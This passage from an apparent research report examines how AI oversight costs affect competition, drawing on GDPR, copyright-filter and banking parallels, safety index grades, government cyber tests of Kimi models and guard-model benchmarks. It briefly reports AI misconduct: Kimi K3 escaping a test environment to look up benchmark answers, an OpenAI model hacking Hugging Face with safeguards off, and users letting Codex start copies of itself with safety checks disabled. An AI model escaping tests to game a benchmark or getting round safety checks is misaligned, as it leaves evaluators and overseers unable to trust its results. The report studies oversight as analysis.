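
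This gain depends on how high the fixed cost is. At 156, the seven firms would again make no profit. A firm that pushes for such a rule must also be confident that it will stay in the market. A few million dollars would drive out a frontier developer only if it was about to leave anyway, but could determine whether a small developer behind the frontier trains a model at all.

### The charge of regulatory capture

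Critics say the AI laboratories are pursuing this kind of strategy through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) compares the laboratories with US airlines, whose regulator approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Vipra and Korinek point out that capture can also take the opposite form, in which firms use their influence to avoid rules that would benefit the public.

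In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement disputing what he called inaccurate claims (Fortune, 2025). Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys".

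The model gives Sacks's charge some support in principle, since a costly rule can keep small firms out. But the main duties in California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would do little to hurt start-ups. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Anthropic had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill.

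A year after Sacks's attack, other critics accused Anthropic of wanting rules that were too weak. The company had given some congressional offices a draft of a federal safety bill, which then leaked. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called it "a bad joke". A month earlier, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, had warned against leaving regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI, but he also thought it would be foolish to have no regulation.

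*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the risk threshold came from California's law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, but thought a power to halt models also needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards. It looked to him as if Anthropic had put its business interests first in the draft.

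Sacks thought Anthropic's rules would cost start-ups too much, while Merchant and Mowshowitz thought they would not restrain Anthropic enough. A bill that allows intervention only when a catastrophe is imminent would cost most small developers almost nothing, so it would not raise rivals' costs.

The federal draft could still help the largest developers, because it would override some state laws. Cimino said that Congress should override them only in return for a stronger national standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to leave the states a larger role. If the federal standard were weaker than the state laws, the savings would go mainly to the large developers, which bear most of the duties under those laws.

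## What did compliance costs do to competition in other industries?

No study has yet isolated the effect of oversight costs on the structure of the AI market. An OECD paper, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), calls AI's implications for competition "underexplored". *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is the closest theoretical work. In its model, firms that build products on a language model will pay more for a safer one, and competition among these firms generally increases investment in safety. Audits and fines also increase this investment, but they lower profits and might slow adoption. The paper does not model firms driving others out of the market, which it leaves for later work.

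Early evidence on the EU AI Act doesn't settle the question either. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared approvals of AI medical devices before and after the Act's announcement. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey of European developers at small technology companies. A third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, largely because of data handling and safety checks, and another 60% had made no such changes. Neither the approval counts nor the survey answers measure market share. The OECD reports that the number of AI developers has grown and prices have fallen, but both could have happened even if oversight costs had kept some firms out.

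We therefore have to use evidence from older rules. The best-studied is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how firms collect and use personal data. It took effect on May 25, 2018, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### Websites and their vendors

Most websites use other companies' software to show ads, count visitors or play videos. Under the GDPR, a website can be liable for what these vendors do with its visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied which vendors websites dropped as a result in *Privacy & market concentration* (2022). They scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times, from two days before the GDPR's compliance deadline until December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France.

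The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a drop of 15%. Small vendors lost more than large ones, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market rose by 17%. The table shows the index for some of the categories:

| Type of vendor | Just before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
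| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

Google and Facebook account for the overall increase. Without them, the index would have fallen by 6%. When a site used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without tools for privacy notices and consent, so visitors' choices about consent don't seem to be the reason. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors because these vendors offer better products or lower legal risk.

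By the end of the year, the average site used as many vendors as it had before the deadline, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. Only some categories still differed. Advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, remained 6.3% more concentrated than before.

The law may still have had a lasting effect despite the recovery. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, so without the law the average site might have had about 15 vendors by December instead of 14.6. Weak enforcement may also have encouraged websites to take vendors back. Regulators didn't fine any website for using cookies, the small files that identify visitors, in breach of the GDPR until December 2020. Johnson and colleagues also had no unaffected group of websites for comparison, since many sites outside the EU changed their behaviour too. They trust their estimate for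 the first week most, because other trends had little time to affect it.

The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* cites the 17% increase as proof of "immediate consolidation" but doesn't mention that it disappeared within seven months. The think tank also reports that profits fell by 12% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. This gap is better evidence of an unequal burden, but lower profits don't necessarily change market shares.

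### How much did Google gain?

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found that the index rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7%, a tenth of the increase that Johnson and colleagues found. They followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, which allowed them to adjust for earlier trends.

The two teams measured different things. Peukert and colleagues counted each of a vendor's web domains separately, which gave Google, with its many domains, a much larger starting share. Their data also came from servers in California, so they may have missed changes that websites made only for European visitors.

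Google and many of its competitors lost some business after the law took effect, but Google lost relatively less. Its overall share rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points in analytics, from 39.4%, and 0.4 points in advertising, but lost 1.1 points in video players. Less popular websites cut back the most, which suggests that the law was harder on small organizations.

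Peukert and colleagues warn that other events may have influenced their results. *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026) compared publishers subject to the law with publishers that were not, and found that the law removed about four trackers per publisher, or 14.79%. If the comparison publishers also cut trackers, as Johnson and colleagues' results suggest, the true effect was larger. The study covered 20 months after the law took effect. According to HEC Paris, the number of trackers dropped after Google was fined €50 million in 2019 but later rebounded.

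This case resembles AI oversight most closely where one firm is held responsible for another's product. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications might choose a well-known supplier over a start-up because it expects fewer questions from its regulator. Legal uncertainty could strengthen this preference. Websites didn't know how strictly regulators would interpret the GDPR, and AI developers can't yet be sure which safeguards the EU will accept as "appropriate". If banks respond as websites did, some may drop small suppliers around December 2027, when the EU's duties for high-risk systems begin, and return to them if enforcement is weak.

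The market for compliance tools may be another parallel. The use of privacy compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of 2018, while the market's concentration index rose by more than half. The market was tiny, with about one vendor for every 25 websites even after this growth, so a few customers could change market shares a lot. But if many AI developers buy their monitors from the same few companies, oversight could create another concentrated market.

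The main difference between the GDPR and AI monitoring is that the GDPR restricts data that advertising vendors need, while a monitor makes a model more expensive to run but usually doesn't stop the developer from selling it.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

A rule can also reduce competition by discouraging new products, which doesn't show up in the market shares of existing firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect in quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

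The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or 32%, between late 2017 and the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. Most had hardly any users. Together, the apps that left around the time the law took effect accounted for an average of only 3.3% of total usage. If their users had moved to the remaining apps in proportion to those apps' popularity, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would have risen by about 7%.

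The fall in new apps may have mattered more. Janßen and colleagues estimate that 47.2% fewer apps entered the store after the law took effect. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the missing apps included some that many people would have used. The decline also lasted longer than the changes in website vendors. About 200,000 new apps appeared each quarter in 2016 and 2017, but only about 60,000 appeared each quarter in 2020.

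Researchers disagree about how much of this the GDPR caused. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. According to the reply, Google's store lost more than 600,000 apps between late March and the end of April 2018, before the law took effect, and another 750,000 between May 19 and October. On these figures, about 45% of the decline came too early to be a direct response to the deadline. Quarterly data can't show this, because April and June fall in the same quarter. The total number of apps in Apple's store also barely changed between the first and third quarters of 2018.

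Google's clean-up is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because the number of new apps halved in Apple's store too. But the decline began in 2017 in both stores, before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, though developers may also have been running out of easy ideas. In the EU, 42% of developers' apps left, compared with between 38% and 50% in six countries outside it, so comparing countries doesn't help to isolate the law's effect.

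The team's survey of 650 German app developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, but respondents may have blamed the law for decisions they would have made anyway.

New firms also need investors. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that American investors' deals with EU start-ups fell from around 80 a month to 50, while their deals with American start-ups rose. However, European investors made fewer deals on both sides of the Atlantic, so EU compliance costs may not be the only cause of the fall.

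The app study is more relevant to start-ups that build on another company's model than to firms that train their own. Apps and many products built on an AI model can be cheap to make, so a few thousand euros for legal advice may determine whether they are worth launching. A firm that spends $84 million on a training run will hardly cancel it over such a sum. The GDPR both raised many apps' costs and reduced their advertising income, so the same compliance cost alone should have a smaller effect.

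### Copyright filters

Automated copyright filters are the closest technical parallel to AI monitors. YouTube's Content ID compares each uploaded video with reference files from copyright owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or earn money from ads shown with it. In *How Google Fights Piracy* (2018), Google said it had invested more than $100 million in the system, including staff and computing. For comparison, $100 million is about 0.9% of YouTube's advertising revenue for 2018 alone, which was about $11 billion.

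Smaller platforms could build their own filter or license one. According to Engine, a lobby group for American start-ups, the music platform SoundCloud spent more than €5 million on its filter and needed at least seven full-time employees to maintain it. Engine said a medium-sized platform would pay $10,000 to $50,000 a month to license a filter from Audible Magic. That is $120,000 to $600,000 a year, or 1.2% to 6% of revenue for a platform with $10 million in annual revenue. Engine was campaigning against mandatory filters, so it had a reason to choose high figures.

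Licensing a filter is much cheaper than building one, but it doesn't remove the legal risk. The video site Veoh began using Audible Magic's filter in 2007, and Universal Music sued it for copyright infringement the same year. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009 but went bankrupt in 2010. Its founder blamed the weak economy and the distraction of the legal battles. Defending safeguards in court could also cost a small AI developer more than running them.

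The EU's 2019 copyright directive made large platforms responsible for keeping out works that copyright owners have identified. It requires "best efforts" that meet high industry standards. Like the AI Act, it doesn't name a technology, but in practice platforms often need a filter to comply. How much a platform must do depends partly on its size and the cost of suitable tools.

Platforms have lighter duties if they have operated in the EU for less than three years and have a yearly turnover below €10 million. They must try to get licences and must remove works when owners complain, but they don't have to prevent uploads. If they have more than 5 million visitors a month, they must also try to keep removed works from returning. The directive excludes non-profit encyclopedias, such as Wikipedia, and sites for sharing open-source software.

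The exemption protects new firms but not small firms in general, because a platform loses it after three years even if it has hardly grown. The revenue threshold in the American AI laws has no such time limit.

Content ID and AI monitors both have a high fixed cost, and smaller firms can buy either kind of tool from a vendor. But a copyright filter looks for copies of known works, while an AI monitor often has to judge a request that nobody has made before, so it needs more testing and makes different mistakes. Content ID had also earned copyright owners more than $3 billion by 2018, and YouTube keeps a share of the advertising revenue from matched videos. A monitor that blocks requests for weapons has no such income. These cases show what filters cost, but not how many platforms closed or never started because of them.

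### Community banks

Critics of regulation often point to American banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, tightened rules to keep large banks from endangering the economy. The R Street Institute argues that the law hurt small banks most. It cites a 30% fall in the number of community banks between 2012 and 2019, from 6,802 to 4,750, and more than $38.9 billion in compliance costs for the law as a whole by 2018.

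Small banks had been disappearing long before Dodd-Frank. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the number of US banks and savings institutions fell from 17,901 in 1984 to 7,357 in 2011, or about 3.2% a year. If community banks had continued to decline at this rate from 2012 through 2019, about 5,230 would have remained. On this estimate, the earlier trend explains about three-quarters of the fall that the R Street Institute cites.

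The other quarter, about 480 banks, is the most we could attribute to new causes, of which Dodd-Frank is only one. This estimate is rough because the earlier trend had its own causes, including a wave of failures in the 1980s and laws that made it easier for banks to merge across state lines. Without these, the number of banks might have fallen more slowly after 2011, in which case more of the decline could be due to Dodd-Frank.

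Very few new banks opened after the crisis, which also reduced the total number of banks. Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* that at least 75% of the drop in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation. Low interest rates and a weak economy had made opening a bank less profitable.

Dodd-Frank required stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a crisis, only from banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The R Street Institute says the law required similar tests from banks of very different sizes, but community banks, which the institute itself defines as having less than $10 billion in assets, were exempt.

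Like AI developers, banks need specialists to comply with complicated rules, and a small bank has less income to pay them. The $10 billion threshold also resembles the revenue threshold in the American AI laws. But Dodd-Frank contained hundreds of separate rules, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. We have decades of earlier data on banks, whereas the AI market changed leaders within three years, so it will be even harder to tell what would have happened there without new rules.

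### Small farms

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 led to new rules for American fruit and vegetable farms, including requirements for clean water and staff training. The R Street Institute cites a Food and Drug Administration estimate that farms with yearly sales of $25,000 to $250,000 spend 6% of sales on compliance. Since average net farm income is about 10% of sales, the institute concludes that compliance takes roughly 60% of small farms' profits.

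For a farm with $100,000 in sales, this would be $6,000 out of a profit of $10,000. But the 10% profit margin is an average for all farms, and many small ones earn less or rely on income from other jobs. Many small farms are also exempt. The produce rules don't apply to farms that sell $25,000 of produce or less. A farm with less than $500,000 in food sales is exempt from most of the rules if it sells mainly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops nearby.

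The institute adds that "agricultural consolidation continues", but consolidation began well before the rules. According to the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Three Decades of Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture* (2018), half of all cropland in 1982 was on farms with at least 589 acres of cropland. By 2012 that figure had doubled to 1,201 acres. The largest produce farms didn't have to comply until January 2018, and the smallest covered farms had until January 2020. The rules may have accelerated consolidation among fruit and vegetable growers, but we can't tell from the general trend.

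The 6% burden is close to what a medium-sized platform might have paid for a copyright filter, and much lower than the 16% of computing spending we estimated for a start-up's fixed oversight costs. As with AI, some of the cost may result from customers' requirements rather than the law, since many supermarkets already required food safety audits from their suppliers. The farm exemption depends partly on who buys the product, whereas coverage under the American AI laws depends on the developer's computing and revenue.

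## Do smaller developers run weaker checks?

A developer that can't afford thorough checks can stay in the market by running a weaker monitor, or none at all, and its customers may never find out. Oversight costs would then make products less safe without changing anybody's market share. We can look for this in expert ratings of developers' safety practices, government tests of their models, and developers' own publications.

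### How nine companies score

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts rates companies twice a year. In July 2026 the panel graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The panel used public data and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

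In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where 4 is an A and 0 is an F (eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral failed.

DeepSeek and Mistral are much smaller than the three leaders, which fits the idea that small developers do less. But xAI has some of the largest data centres in the industry and also failed, so money clearly isn't enough to earn a good grade. Z.ai, a Chinese firm about the size of our mid-sized developer, passed on a modest budget.

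Grades can also change faster than budgets. In the seven months after the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The companies' finances probably didn't change that much in so short a time, so these moves more likely reflect what the companies decided to do or publish.

The index is only indirect evidence about monitors. A small firm with nobody to write a safety framework loses marks even if it runs a good classifier. eWeek also cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

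The panel also found that the four highest-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). A pause costs far more than a monitor, since delaying even one product by a week can cost nearly as much as a year of the cheapest checks. A laboratory could therefore drop its promise to pause and still improve its monitors.

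OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, a model it announced in September 2026, show what a large developer can add. They include training to refuse harmful hacking requests, protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But a large developer may not always use the safeguards it has. OpenAI had turned off its usual ones for a test in which one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

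### Government tests of a Chinese model

More direct evidence comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In one test, the model had to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. K3 scored 32%, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's computer. The most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

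In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. They probably tested a hosted version, on which Moonshot could still have run a monitor.

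The institutes switched off the safeguards that the public versions of the American models have, in order to measure what the models could do, so the tests don't show how much better those safeguards are.

### Why a developer might leave out a check

Moonshot may have been unable to afford a monitor or unwilling to run one. It may have thought K3 was too weak to need one. Or it may have seen little point in monitoring its hosted model when anyone could soon download the weights and run them without a monitor.

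Cost seems unlikely to be why a firm that can train such a model would run weaker checks. We estimated that a mid-sized developer could monitor one area of harm with a cascade that uses about 1.1% of its computing budget. Reflection AI, which is also behind the frontier, has built its own probe to detect hacking.

Other developers have argued openly that a weaker model carries less risk. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines explains how it decided whether to publish the weights of its Inkling models. It mainly asked whether publishing them would add a material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, though it did not think a "no" was enough by itself.

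OpenAI used a similar argument for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI first trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. These copies still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" danger level. The result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. A small developer could make the same argument but might skip the extra training needed to test it.

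A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on separate hacking tasks and simulated networks. It estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025 (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The gap may have widened again since that estimate, because the newest closed models were unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to these abilities, which open-weight models did not yet have.

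### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took more care with K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training after the main stage. As Moonshot increased this training, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it this.

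*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

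| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker would hardly notice the difference between 81% and 90.5%, since it is easy to try again after a failure. But the removal put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that push hacking ability beyond what already exists (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, who can use them, for example, to find flaws in old software that nobody has checked for years.

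The *Deep Ignorance* filter was more thorough, and a model trained with it scored close to chance on one biology test. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the start of training, whereas K3.1 Pro began as a model that could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. Hacking ability may also be harder to remove than biology knowledge because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

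Maier points out that Moonshot disclosed nothing about its training data or compute, so we can only guess what the removal cost. If Moonshot screened a trillion tokens with a classifier the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, at the efficiency of that paper's training runs, the screening would have taken about 390 chip-hours, or $1,200 at $3 per chip-hour. Training a second version of the model for comparison probably cost far more.

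The removal doesn't seem to have reduced K3.1 Pro's general coding ability much. Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. Measuring any loss would require the model's scores on this test with and without the removal.

Moonshot had several reasons to act. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking technology the week before. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned chips. In August, K3 drew criticism for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. We can't tell whether this pressure or the model's growing ability mattered more.

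### When others run the model

Unlike a monitor, removing material from the training data still has an effect once the weights are public, at least until somebody trains the model on that material. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the developer loses control over the model upon release. The developer also can't recall the copies, which is why UK AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

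A licence gives the developer some influence. Under Kimi K3's licence, certain businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot could require a monitor in these agreements. But companies that use the model only internally don't need an agreement, and criminals would ignore the licence.

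The monitoring is therefore up to whoever deploys the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to decide, before they connect an agent to real data, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A law can require a bank to make these arrangements, but each bank then has its own fixed costs. If 100 companies ran the same open-weight model and each spent the $315,000 a year we estimated for a start-up, they would spend $31.5 million a year in total, nearly eight times our estimate of the fixed costs for a mid-sized developer that monitors its own model.

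The true figure could be higher, because we assumed that the start-up's supplier already checked for weapons. With an open-weight model, perhaps nobody does.

### Evidence that would separate the reasons

Each reason for a weak check predicts different behaviour:

| Reason | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Cost | Small developers add checks when the price falls |
| Lack of will | Developers leave out cheap checks, or add them only under pressure |
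| Lower risk | A developer strengthens its checks as its models improve |
| No control over public weights | A developer monitors its own hosted service but not other people's copies |

The test of K3 suggests that lack of control wasn't Moonshot's only reason, because the hosted version apparently had no effective block either. xAI's failing grade seems to result more from a lack of will than a lack of money. Either lower risk or lack of will could explain Moonshot's change of approach between K3 and K3.1 Pro, because the model became more capable at the same time as the company came under more pressure.

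Testers could learn more by sending the same harmful requests to every developer's public service with all safeguards on, then repeating the test after a good monitor became available for free. If only the small developers improved, cost had probably kept them from running better checks. Developers could also publish what they spend on monitors, along with comparisons like Moonshot's.

### Users who switch the checks off

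Even a good monitor protects only users who keep it on. In its default mode, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks the user before it acts outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that these interruptions can make people less safe. Some users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the restrictions. Others approve commands without fully understanding them.

A third group writes rules that are too broad. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write. One user had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safety checks off. These people work at a leading AI company, so a larger budget or more expertise doesn't solve the problem.

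OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a model approves most requests, partly to give users less reason to remove the restrictions. By April 2026, this mode accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app.

But the reviews use tokens, and the customer who complained about them on OpenAI's forum also asked how to disable them. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, another user replies that anyone who finds the reviews too expensive can return to manual approval or loosen the rules. Either change would probably weaken the protection, since the people in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands.

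A slightly worse monitor can therefore be the better choice if more people keep it on. Suppose one monitor stops 89% of dangerous actions, but a fifth of users switch it off and use no other. Across all users it stops 71%, so a cheaper monitor that stops 75% and that everyone keeps on would do better. Developers can also remove the financial reason to switch a monitor off by making it free, as Anthropic now does for its subscribers.

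### How a weak rule can lower safety

A legal minimum might seem the obvious remedy for weak checks, but it can change who does the safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a "generalist", which makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which turns it into a product. The game has four steps:

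1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
2. The generalist decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety, or stays out.
3. The specialist adds performance and safety of its own, or stays out.
4. The two firms share the revenue from the product.

In the simplest example, revenue equals performance plus safety, and each firm gets half. A firm that adds an amount x to either one pays x². Performance and safety don't affect each other here, so we can work out the result for safety alone.

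Without a rule, adding x to safety earns a firm 0.5x and costs it x², so its best choice is x = 0.25. Both firms add this much, which brings the product's safety to 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this, so the rule seems harmless. But the generalist can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The generalist's revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves a cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises:

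| | No rule | Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist | Minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by generalist | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by specialist | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the product | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Generalist's profit from safety | 0.1875 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit from safety | 0.1875 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The rule makes the product less safe and takes most of the specialist's profit from safety. The specialist stays in the market because it also earns money from performance. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. Below 0.375, the generalist prefers to keep investing. Above 0.5, the product is safer than it would be without the rule, but the specialist still bears the cost.

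Strict enough regulation of both firms can increase what each one earns, as the last column shows. The firms wouldn't reach this result by themselves, even if they promised each other to try, because once the generalist had added 0.5, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, and the generalist knows this in advance. A rule that binds both firms solves this by preventing the specialist from adding less than the rule requires.

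Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in this way whenever costs are quadratic, as in the example, and both firms would invest in safety and performance without a rule. Their proof requires that work on safety doesn't make work on performance too much more expensive. In simulations, the effect persisted when the firms could negotiate how to share the revenue. The effect can also occur when weak rules apply to both firms, but not when a rule applies only to the generalist.

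The result depends on other assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. Otherwise, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, so a rule could not reduce that investment. It also assumes that the specialist obeys the rule and that the generalist can rely on this. Finally, the game has only one generalist. If there were several, one that neglected safety might lose its customers to another.

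The specialist must also be able to supply whatever safety the generalist leaves out. A start-up can add a monitor to another firm's model, but it can't screen that model's training data. Laufer and colleagues' game also assumes that adapting a model never makes it less safe, though they acknowledge that it can.

California, New York and Illinois place their main duties on large model developers, so their laws shouldn't backfire in this way. The EU regulates both the most capable models and the high-risk products that firms build on AI. The danger is probably greatest when a firm builds a high-risk product on a model below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model's developer has no duty to reduce systemic risks, and might leave most of the safety work to a start-up that can't do it as well.

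## Can shared tools and services make oversight cheap?

A start-up that has to supply its own checks can download a guard model, which is a ready-made monitor, or pay a cloud company to check its text. Developers also share lists of known threats and filters for training data, and governments pay for some of the computing.

### Public guard models

A guard model saves its user the cost of labelling examples and training a classifier. The number of examples used in training has grown quickly. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares guard models, lists 13,997 training examples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023 and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. Anyone can download both models. The latest Llama Guard has 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

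Both models apply their makers' categories of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons about whether a text breaks a policy the user has written, so a firm can change its rules without new labels or training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two sizes, both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. The smaller has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

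This flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. On OpenAI's own test with several policies, the larger version was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI uses the same approach internally, and in some launches this safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute.

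### How well they work

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 monitors from 17 developers. None of the three sells a guard model, whereas an earlier comparison came from a vendor that put its own products at the top of most categories. They used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and a similar set of answers:

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers caught |
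|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
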